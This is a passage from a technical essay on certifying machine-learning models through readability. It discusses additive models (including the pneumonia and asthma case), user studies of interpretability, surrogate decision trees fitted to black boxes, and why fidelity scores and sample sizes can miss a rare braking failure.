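Here x₁ to xₚ are the input features, and each f is the curve for one of them. E[y] is the expected outcome, which is a probability if the model predicts whether a patient will die. β₀ is a baseline, and g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added. That scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If about 10% of patients die, the baseline is about −2.2. If the values from a patient's curves add up to +1, the total is −1.2, which corresponds to a risk of 23%.

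The reviewer reads the model by checking whether the rises and falls in each curve make sense. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built, being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 contributes +0.35, so the older patient has nearly twice the odds of dying if everything else is equal. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which the reviewer reads from heat maps.

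The explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, is a modern version of this design. Its curves are step functions, so they look like staircases. They explain individual decisions exactly, because the model makes each decision by adding up the contributions shown on the curves.

Curves show rare conditions more clearly than averages do. A curve for the fault flag would have two levels, and the plot would give the rare one as much room as the common one. If an additive model had learned not to brake when the flag was on, the reviewer would see a steep drop in the curve, no matter how rarely the flag came on.

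### When a readable model is too big to read

Rudin suggests that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. She says that common tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Few reviewers would check 200 conditions with the care that a safety decision needs.

Better algorithms can shorten a needlessly long tree, but sometimes a model's accuracy depends on its length. In the comparison on 40 datasets, two more compact readable models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the three leaders on a 100-point scale. The model with conditional curves has the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. On a bicycle-hire dataset, a version with an average of 4.6 conditional interactions closed 62% of the gap to XGBoost, while a more complex version with an average of 9.8 closed 85%. Rudin's claims about accuracy and readability can therefore each be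 true of some model without both being true of the same one.

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days. It had nearly 4,000 features and more than 4,000 terms. Anyone could plot any term, but the researchers discussed the model's predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model. They acknowledged that experts can't examine so many terms carefully and suggested sorting them by importance.

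The choice of measure then determines whether a rare hazard ranks first or last. Ranking terms by how much accuracy falls when developers remove them would put the braking model's fault flag at the bottom. The flag would be at or near the top if terms were ranked by the largest contribution each can make to any single prediction. Caruana and colleagues recommend a mixture of measures, but a certifier worried about rare failures would do better to insist on the largest contribution.

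Even a few curves can combine in more ways than anyone can inspect. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains how to rewrite an additive model with stepped curves as a decision tree. With ten features and five steps per curve, that tree could have 5¹⁰ leaves, or nearly 10 million. A reviewer who approves all ten curves has not checked those combinations, and several contributions that each look reasonable could add up to a bad decision.

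### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested machine learning as a way to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77.

The team also tested a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that it lowered their risk below that of other patients. But hospitals would have used the prediction to decide whom to admit. They might have sent a patient with asthma home because of her low predicted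 risk, and she would have missed the treatment that made the risk low.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without these patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

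Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in 2015. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, with 46 features for each. Their additive model, with ten extra terms for pairs of features, scored 0.8576 on the test patients. The better of two black boxes scored 0.8493 and logistic regression scored 0.8432. One of the additive model's curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Others showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these results had the same cause as the asthma result.

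The 1990s team had not noticed these other patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease to the list. It says the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The team was therefore right to be cautious about unknown errors.

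Accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem, because doctors had given the test patients the same kind of care as the training patients. Patients with asthma survived more often in both groups, so predicting low risk for them improved the model's score. Caruana (2022) makes this point in slides for a talk and adds that the model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, while a hospital would use the prediction to change that care. Testing the model on more patients who had received the usual care would have made the error look better supported.

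Reading the model revealed the error because the asthma curve went in the opposite direction from what doctors knew. The developers could then delete the curve or redraw it. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the overall prediction. But deletion may not go far enough, because it treats asthma as irrelevant, and Caruana and colleagues say that patients with asthma are at much higher risk outside hospital. How far to raise the curve is a medical judgement, since the records contain few patients with asthma whom doctors sent home.

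### What a reviewer without medical knowledge would miss

Even a layperson would probably find the asthma curve strange, because most people know that asthma is bad for the lungs. Other curves are easier to misread. The model gives a low risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is recorded as 0. A 0 means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal, and doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. A reviewer who didn't know this might conclude that very low readings are healthy.

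Experts can be unsure as well. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat people over 85 differently or is a model error. They could not settle either question from the curve. In his slides, Caruana advises suspicion of jumps at round numbers because they almost always come from human behaviour or policy. A reviewer can apply that advice without medical training, and software can pick out some odd segments.

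Errors that look normal are more dangerous. Suppose aggressive treatment had hidden half the danger that cancer adds to pneumonia. The cancer curve would still have gone up, as doctors expect, and probably nobody would have asked whether it went up enough. Zapata Gonzalez stresses that a readable model, like any other predictive model, relies on correlations and does not show what would happen if its users changed something. A reviewer would already need to know roughly what the right answer was to recognize that a plausible curve is too low.

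Reviewers can therefore catch only the errors that conflict with something they know, and in rare conditions even specialists may know little.

### Curves with little or no evidence behind them

A plotted curve alone doesn't show how much data supports each part of it. In the pneumonia model, the risk appears to fall after age 100, but Caruana and colleagues think this is probably false because very few patients were 95 or older. Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody measured it or that it was assumed to be normal, and no patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120. The curve still crosses this range. The researchers discovered the gap because the curve's odd shape made them check the data. They recommend showing error bars and the amount of data alongside each curve, and a certifier could reasonably refuse curves without them.

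A stepped curve normally continues at its last level beyond the end of the data. The oldest patients in the pneumonia data were 106, so a patient aged 110 would get the same doubtful reduction in risk as they did. The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no input. If a carmaker trains a braking model on 10,000 random cases, there is a 37% chance that the fault flag is off in all of them. The flag's curve would then be flat, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the flag makes no difference.

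Different training methods can also produce different curves from the same data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several ways of fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models could differ or even contradict each other. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. The researchers judged tree-based additive models, which include the newer explainable boosting machine, to be the most trustworthy.

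These contradictions are an awkward consequence of Rudin's Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data almost equally well. If the set contains many different models, one of them is probably readable, but several readable ones may disagree. Rudin sees this as a chance for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them. In rare conditions, though, they may have little basis for choosing, because a large change to a curve there hardly affects accuracy. A certifier could still ask the applicant to fit several additive models and show where their curves diverge, since the data don't determine what the model should do there.

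Some hazards don't appear in any curve because no input records them. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes a model that fails to use the information in its inputs from inputs that don't contain the information. In the second case a better model doesn't help, and developers have to measure something new. Suppose a car on ice should brake 2.5 seconds before a collision, but only one car in 1,000 is on ice and the model has no input for road surface. The most accurate answer at 2.5 seconds is still "do not brake". A reviewer could read the entire model and find every line reasonable, but because the model is readable, she can see which inputs it uses and ask why road surface is not among them.

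### Do people catch mistakes when they can see the workings?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The simplest version multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 per square foot and subtracted $260,000.

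In the first experiment, some people saw these workings and others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the rounded predictions nearly always matched, so that only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

Ten of the apartments were typical and the last two were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model valued at $1.19 million although it had sold for about $649,000. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

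People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were much better at anticipating its predictions, but this did not help them decide when to follow it. On typical apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the workings corrected the model less than people who couldn't.

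| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the workings on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | smaller corrections without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

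The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the model's workings had no effect. The results for the real two-bathroom apartment were less clear. In the first two experiments, seeing the workings did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction, but those who saw the workings made less accurate final estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning about the odd combination of rooms removed the difference. They suggest that software warn users about unusual inputs, and that users make their own estimate before they see the model's.

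Later studies fit the general warning but tested different tasks. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Participants saw bar charts of how much weight each model gave its features. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time with charts of random numbers, 50.9% and 54.2% with charts of two simple readable models, and 61.6% with charts from SHAP, a method for explaining black boxes. SHAP's advantage came almost entirely from one of two versions of the data. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect.

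In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess which wrong label an image classifier had given a picture. Showing them a visual interpretation of the classifier's decision lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%.

The participants in all these studies were members of the public doing short online tasks. A certifier has more training, more time and a different job. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their unusual apartments by reading the model, seeing that it added $350,000 per bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, and looking for apartments it would misprice as a result. Their participants could see the same number but judged one apartment at a time, and most of the apartments were ordinary. A certifier can work as the researchers did, by asking, for each line of the model, which permitted input would make it do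 the most harm. For the line about the fault flag, that input is a collision less than 2 seconds away.

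## Fitting a decision tree to imitate a black box

If nobody can read the deployed model, the applicant can fit a decision tree to its outputs and submit the tree. The certifier can then question each line of the tree, as she would with a readable model. But she can't question conditions that the tree leaves out, and the usual fitting procedure tends to leave out rare ones, even when they are dangerous.

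### The procedure

Like any global surrogate, the tree is fitted to the black box's recorded outputs. Developers choose the inputs, record the outputs, grow the tree one question at a time until it is large enough, perhaps prune some branches, and read the result. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, does most of this in three lines of Python. The first line records a neural network's outputs on the inputs it was trained on, and the other two fit a tree that uses at most three questions for any input.

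The tree learns from the black box's outputs, even where they are wrong. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) uses the same method on a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, and counts any disagreement as a fault in the rules. This is the right standard because a surrogate is meant to explain the model. If a surrogate brakes where the braking model wrongly does not, it explains the model less accurately, even though its decision is better.

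The certifier reads the tree by following each path from the top question to a leaf and writing that path as a rule, such as "if a collision is under 2 seconds away, brake".

### Where the inputs come from

The training data are the easiest inputs to use. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, an article about insurance pricing, recommends a new dataset instead. It also warns that a surrogate can match the black box closely on one subset of the data but be inaccurate on another. A new dataset doesn't solve this problem for the braking model if it also comes from ordinary driving, because 10,000 such cases will probably contain no failure.

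Developers can also invent inputs, because they can run the black box on anything. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) did this by making small random changes to recorded cases. In its tests on real datasets, each categorical feature had a 1 in 7 chance of moving to a neighbouring category. If a carmaker did this to the fault flag, the flag would be on in about 14% of the generated cases instead of 0.01%. The model would fail in about 1.4% of the generated cases, or about 20 out of 1,400.

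The algorithm would probably still omit the flag. It can split on a feature only if the recorded cases at that point in the tree differ on it. About 1,000 of the 10,000 recorded cases have a collision under 2 seconds away, and there is a 90% chance that the flag is off in all of them. If it is, the algorithm cannot split on the flag there, no matter how many flagged cases it has generated. A certifier therefore needs to know which splits the algorithm could choose from, as well as where the inputs came from.

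Invented inputs can also be impossible, such as a pregnant man, and a short tree may waste some of its few questions on them.

### How the algorithm chooses a question

The standard rule uses Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the outputs in a group of cases are:

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group with output k. The impurity is 0 if every case has the same output and 0.5 if the cases are divided equally between two outputs. The algorithm tries every feature and threshold, and picks the split that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size. It then repeats this within each group and never revises an earlier split.

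The braking model brakes in 9.999% of cases, so the impurity at the top of the tree is 1 − 0.09999² − 0.90001², or about 0.18. The table gives each impurity as a contribution to the average over all cases.

| Possible split | Impurity before | Impurity after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, at the top | 0.17998 | 0.00002 | 0.17996 |
| Fault flag, at the top | 0.17998 | 0.17998 | 0.000002 |
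| Fault flag, after the split on time to collision | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00002 |

The first split leaves one group in which the model never brakes. The other group contains 99,990 cases per million in which it brakes and ten in which it doesn't. That group has an impurity of 0.0002 and makes up a tenth of all cases, so it contributes 0.00002 to the tree's total impurity. A split on the flag would remove this remaining impurity, but the reduction is 9,000 times smaller than the one from the first split.

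With unlimited data and only two features, the algorithm would still split on the flag, because no other split would reduce the impurity as much. A real network has many more features, so the algorithm could make hundreds of harmless distinctions first. Mairhöfer and colleagues also point out that CART, the usual algorithm, tends to favour features with many possible thresholds, because they offer more chances of a large reduction than a yes-or-no flag, which has only one.

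CTree, another method in the 2026 comparison, first tests which feature is associated with the outputs and then looks for a threshold. This should suit a rare flag better. Suppose a collision is under 2 seconds away in 10,000 cases, and the model brakes in all of them except the one where the flag is on. If the flag and the output were unrelated, the probability of this match would be 1 in 10,000, so the test would pick out the flag even though splitting on it hardly changes the impurity. CTree could still reject the split if it required more than one case in each group.

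### Stopping and pruning

Developers often set a minimum number of cases per leaf. If the minimum is 20, the tree can split on the fault flag only if the sample contains at least 20 failures. A random sample of 2 million cases contains 20 failures on average, but it has only a 53% chance of containing at least that many. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 2.8 million cases.

A minimum like this makes sense for a tree that predicts real outcomes, because one unusual patient or borrower may be a fluke. The braking model always gives the same output for the same input, so a single flagged case is good evidence of what it does. If the applicant lowered the minimum to 1, a single failure would meet it, and 300,000 cases would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The applicant would also have to remove any rule that stops growth when the reduction in impurity is small, since a threshold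 above 0.00002 would prevent the tree from splitting off the flagged case.

Pruning has a similar purpose. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that pruning is unnecessary when a tree imitates a model that doesn't itself overfit. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) pruned their trees, removing any branch that made no difference to performance on a separate set of cases. The branch for the fault flag is the most important one in the tree, but it would probably make no difference on 10,000 cases of ordinary driving, so pruning would delete it.

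### Generating more cases where there are few

Each split leaves fewer cases for the next one. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tackled this in 1996 with an algorithm called TREPAN. At each node, TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for every split. It draws each feature separately, as often as each value occurs in the training data. It expands nodes in order of this score:

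share of cases that reach the node × share of those that the tree gets wrong

On four datasets, the resulting trees averaged 9 to 12 questions and matched the network on 86% to 96% of test cases.

With TREPAN, finding 20 failures caused by the fault flag would take 200,000 cases instead of 2 million, because every input it generated at the node for imminent collisions would have a collision under 2 seconds away. But 1,000 cases would still have only a 10% chance of including a failure. The node's score would be 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001, a tenth of the score of a node that 1% of cases reach and where the tree is wrong 1% of the time.

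In any case, TREPAN would probably stop before searching for a split. In the 1996 experiments, it turned a node into a leaf once its samples showed with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases there had the same output. Just 59 identical outputs in a row are enough to show that, and the braking model gives the same output in 99.99% of the cases at this node.

The method is more useful for rare combinations of common values. Suppose the flag were on in a fifth of the recorded cases, but never when a collision was near. TREPAN would generate the missing combination because it draws each feature separately. But if the flag were never on in the training data, it would be off in every generated case too.

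Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new cases at every node, but draw them from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the tree the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still differ from the black box, because a small tree may be unable to match it.

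With unlimited data, a tree with three leaves would include the fault flag. But Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples in their experiment on diabetes risk, and a bell curve is a poor model of a flag, which is either on or off. If the flag is on in 1 case in 10,000, a single curve fitted to it has a standard deviation of 0.01 and would almost never generate a value near 1. They say the method extends easily to categories, and a carmaker would need that extension.

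### Trees with a statistical guarantee

Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the black box on no more than a share ε of inputs. If the tree matches the black box on all m sampled cases, the classic formula for a large enough sample is:

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of different trees that the algorithm could have produced.

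*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extended this to trees that get up to k of the sampled cases wrong. The researchers tested four small language models of the BERT family, which filled in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. With ε at 20% and δ at 10%, they needed samples of 124 to 546 cases for trees with 3 to 18 questions. The most frequent rule was that a nurse is "she". There were only 360 possible sentences, so the researchers could have tested them all.

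A tolerance of 20% is far too loose for safety, because a tree that always predicted "don't brake" would disagree with the braking model in only 10% of cases and would pass. To rule out a tree that omits the fault flag, ε has to be just under 0.00001. If there are 1,000 possible trees and δ is 10%, the classic formula gives about 920,000 cases, which a carmaker could easily run through the model.

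The extended formula doesn't work at such a small tolerance. With k = 0 it has an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm, because a step in the proof assumes that ε⁰ is no larger than ε. At a tolerance of 20% this barely matters, but in the braking example it makes the required sample size negative.

Even a correct PAC guarantee covers only the distribution from which the developers drew the inputs. A million cases with the flag off would not show what happens when it is on. Ozaki and colleagues suggest combining the guarantee with TREPAN's extra cases, but note that this would change the distribution and complicate the analysis. The classic formula applies to any black box with two possible outputs, whether it is BERT or a newer language model.

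### Several small models instead of one tree

Developers can also train a network so that a tree can imitate it. In 2019, Wu and colleagues added a training penalty that grew with the average number of tests an imitating tree applied to each input. Using a single tree for all inputs tended to make the network either inaccurate or hard to follow, so they used a separate tree for each of several regions, such as intensive-care patients with different severity scores. They penalised mainly the most complicated regions.

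The trees agreed with their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of cases across six tasks. The researchers didn't want perfect agreement, because they wanted the network to be able to depart from the tree on difficult examples. A certifier may well want closer agreement on those examples, since she most needs to know about them.

The regions could be very useful to her. If the carmaker treated "fault flag on" as a region and generated enough inputs for it, the tree for that region would be a single leaf labelled "do not brake". But someone would first have to suspect that the flag mattered.

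Newer methods also combine several simple models. SLIM, which did well at predicting numbers in the 2026 comparison, fits a simple formula in each leaf so that the tree needs fewer splits. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with hundreds of local explanations and keeps as few as five. One version chooses the set that matches the black box, within a stated error, on as many cases as possible. An explanation of the braking failures would add only 0.001 percentage points to the share of cases matched, so this version would be unlikely to keep it. However, the paper suggests that a new case may be an outlier if none of the chosen explanations fits it, and a certifier could ask for a list of such cases.

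### Converting a forest exactly

A random forest is easier to convert than a neural network, because its trees contain a finite number of thresholds. These divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest gives the same output everywhere inside a box. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) find the smallest single tree that matches the forest in every box, however rarely inputs fall in it. If the braking model were a forest, its exact tree would therefore have to include the fault flag.

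A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest can be very large. Nine features with nine thresholds each divide the input space into a billion boxes, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten small trees, though many forests in use have hundreds. Their forests had an average of 51 leaves each. The exact trees averaged 567 leaves when they minimised depth and 227 when they minimised the number of leaves, with the second average ranging from 12 to 890 across datasets.

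A faster version of the algorithm produces somewhat larger trees that are still exact. It samples 1,000 boxes in a region and, if they all have the same output, uses a solver to prove that the remaining boxes do too before it creates a leaf. TREPAN would create the leaf based on the sample alone.

To make the trees readable, the researchers then pruned every branch that no training case reached. The pruned trees had 33 leaves on average, and accuracy changed only from 0.804 to 0.803. Although this is a sensible way to simplify a classifier, it produces very poor certification evidence because it removes the behaviour that nobody has observed. With 10,000 training cases, pruning would probably remove the failing branch of a braking forest. A certifier should ask for the unpruned tree, even if she needs a computer to search it.

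Mairhöfer and colleagues found in 2026 that ART, a newer method, consistently produced the most compact results. ART builds a new tree whose structure resembles the forest's, but the tree only approximates the forest, so it can't replace an exact conversion.

### Different trees from the same black box

A reviewer usually sees one surrogate tree, although the same procedure might have produced many others. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues fitted 100 trees to imitate one fixed random forest for each of eight datasets, generating new inputs for each tree. When they used nine times as many cases as the training data contained, they got 100 different trees on five of the datasets and at least 70 on each of the others. They counted trees as different even if only a threshold differed, so some of the variation may have been trivial. But the trees matched the forest about as well as more stable ones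 did, so a reviewer could not have detected the instability from how well a tree matched.

To remedy this, they kept generating cases at each split until a new sample would probably lead to the same choice. With up to 500,000 cases per split, they got between 4 and 41 different trees, and the most common one appeared 13 to 86 times out of 100.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to other kinds of surrogate. To choose reliably between two candidates, they need a sample of about this size:

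n > 2z²σ²/d²

Here d is the difference between the candidates' average errors, σ² is the variance of that difference from case to case, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a different choice. For braking trees with and without the fault flag, d and σ² are both about 0.00001, so n is about 540,000. The method compares only the candidates it has generated. If none of them includes the flag, the method can meet the 5% risk limit and still select a tree without the flag.

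Retraining the black box adds further variation. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained ten forests to predict students' grades, each on a different random part of the data, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. In the three forests whose trees left it out, changing the student's gender still moved the predicted grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the black box ignores a feature because the tree omits it.

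The software's random seed can also affect the tree. Wu and colleagues found that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, could produce different trees from the same data because it makes random choices during fitting. The *ReasonX* code fixes the seed for the network but not for the tree. Fixing both would let a certifier reproduce the applicant's tree, but it wouldn't show her which trees other seeds would have produced.

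She could ask the applicant to refit the tree many times with new seeds and samples, and investigate any feature that appears in only some of the trees. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) calls a method stable if it divides the inputs into the same regions after refitting. This is a fairer test than comparing the trees' questions, because two trees can divide the inputs the same way with their questions in a different order. *φ-Table* (2025) found that linear surrogates on some datasets were stable but matched the black box only moderately well, and it recommends reporting stability alongside fidelity.

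The braking surrogate would easily pass a stability test. With 10,000 ordinary cases and a minimum of 20 per leaf, a hundred refits would all produce practically the same tree, and none would split on the fault flag.

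## Measuring how well the imitation matches, and what a high score leaves out

An applicant will usually submit a fidelity score with a surrogate tree. The braking tree that uses only the time to collision would score 99.999%, although it is wrong about every failure.

### Two ways to score a match

When a black box chooses between a few answers, developers usually report the agreement rate. They run the black box f and the surrogate g on n inputs and count how often the outputs are the same:

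agreement rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs match on input xᵢ and 0 if they don't. When the outputs are numbers such as prices, exact matches are rare, so developers report R-squared instead:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the black box's average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting that average, and a negative score means it does worse. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a network had learned the wavy curve x·sin(x), and a straight line fitted to imitate the network scored −0.01. An online catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, also lists mean squared error and distances between outputs as ways to compare the surrogate with the black box.

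R² also works for yes-or-no models if developers count "brake" as 1 and "do not brake" as 0. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with the braking model in 90% of cases, but its R² is −0.11. The tree that uses the time to collision has an R² of 0.9999. R² can therefore help developers detect a surrogate that has learned nothing, but it is no better than the agreement rate for detecting one that misses a rare failure.

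Both scores are averages over a chosen set of inputs, and that choice can affect them more than the surrogate does. In their toy examples, Poyiadzi and colleagues scored trees on an evenly spaced grid covering the whole range of the data. Suppose a certifier used such a grid for the braking model, with times to collision from 0 to 10 seconds and the fault flag on at half of the points. The tree would be wrong at a tenth of the points, so its fidelity would be 90% instead of 99.999%. Neither figure means much unless the applicant also states which inputs it covers.

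Poyiadzi and colleagues used the grid only as an illustration and advise against it in general. One obvious problem is its size, since ten values for each of 20 features would make 10²⁰ points. They also measure fidelity separately for each of the black box's answers, which is a sensible precaution when one answer is much more common than the other. It would not help here, because the ten failures are among the 900,010 cases in which the model does not brake. The tree matches the model in 99.9989% of those cases and in every case where the model brakes.

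### When the black box is wrong

Fidelity measures whether the surrogate matches the black box, regardless of whether the black box is right. For any input, the surrogate can match or differ from the black box, which can itself be right or wrong. The table counts these four combinations in a million braking cases, for the tree that uses only the time to collision and for a larger tree that also uses the fault flag.

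| Situation | Effect on fidelity | Tree without the flag | Tree with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate matches, black box right | raises it | 999,990 | 999,990 |
| Surrogate matches, black box wrong | raises it | 0 | 10 |
| Surrogate differs, black box right | lowers it | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate differs, black box wrong | lowers it | 10 | 0 |

The fidelity score measures how often the surrogate differs from the black box, not how often the black box is wrong. The larger tree has perfect fidelity to a model that fails ten times in a million. It is still a much better explanation, because a certifier can find the failure by reading it.

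The smaller tree makes the right decision in all million cases, so it would score 100% if the applicant tested it against the correct answers. A careless reader might take that score as evidence about the car, even though the car does not use the tree.

In this example every disagreement is a failure, so a list of the disagreements would be far more useful than the rate. A real list would be harder to use because it would be much longer. The best of the TREPAN trees from 1996 matched its network in 96% of cases, and a surrogate with that rate would disagree with its model in 40,000 of a million cases. A certifier looking for ten dangerous disagreements among them could start with the cases in which the surrogate brakes and the model doesn't.

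Eshbaugh shows that a surrogate can match a network well and still lose much of what the network learned. A network predicting medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was 0.67, lower than the 0.78 reached by a linear model trained directly on those costs.

The last comparison is not very surprising, because a linear model fitted to the costs by least squares has the smallest squared error of any linear model on its training data. A linear surrogate could at best equal it there. A certifier learns more from the gap between the surrogate and the network. The surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, but that 8% contained the network's advantage over simpler models.

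Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices is closer to a certifier's problem. Eshbaugh trained the network only on areas in the middle 80% by income, then tested it on the poorest 10% and richest 10% as well.

| Test data | Surrogate's R² with the network | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
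| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Among the richest areas, the network's error was nearly 80% larger than usual, but the fidelity score hardly changed. Among the poorest, the score fell sharply, although the network was almost as accurate as usual. Part of the drop may be due to the formula, since R² falls if the network's outputs vary less within a group. Even so, anyone using low fidelity to find the network's errors would have checked the poorest areas and overlooked the richest, where the errors were larger.

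### How many cases it takes to see a disagreement

If each test case independently has a probability p of showing a disagreement, the probability that n cases show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the braking model and the smaller tree, p is 0.00001.

| Test cases | Chance of seeing no disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

An applicant who tests the tree on 10,000 cases therefore has a 90% chance of being able to report truthfully that it matched the model every time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05, which takes about 300,000 cases.

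A certifier doesn't know p. She knows only that n cases showed no disagreement, and wants to know how large p could still be. A common approach is to rule out any p so large that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

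p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 cases without a disagreement, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 3 in 10,000. That limit is 30 times the true rate in this example, and it would allow up to 300 disagreements a day in a fleet that meets a million cases a day. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With one disagreement in the test instead of none, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

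To show a disagreement rate below one in a billion, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, an applicant would need 3 billion cases with no disagreements. A single car that met one case an hour would take about 340,000 years to collect them, and a fleet that met a million a day would take just over eight years. Comparing the tree and the model on all of those cases would be much faster, taking one machine 35 days at 1,000 comparisons a second.

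The cases also have to be independent, and driving records often aren't. A fault flag tends to stay on once it comes on, so a thousand flagged cases may all come from one car with one broken sensor. Such a record contains much less information about rare conditions than its length suggests. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the applicant sampled, so a clean test in summer does not bound the disagreement rate in winter.

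Even a tight bound on disagreements limits the model's failures only if the surrogate is right. The smaller braking tree always brakes when it should, so every failure of the model is a disagreement with the tree, and a bound on disagreements also bounds failures. But in that case the applicant could have compared the model directly with the requirement to brake, without building a tree. If the tree might be wrong, the count of disagreements leaves out any errors the tree shares with the model.

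### Groups that the average hides

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the overall disagreement as a weighted average:

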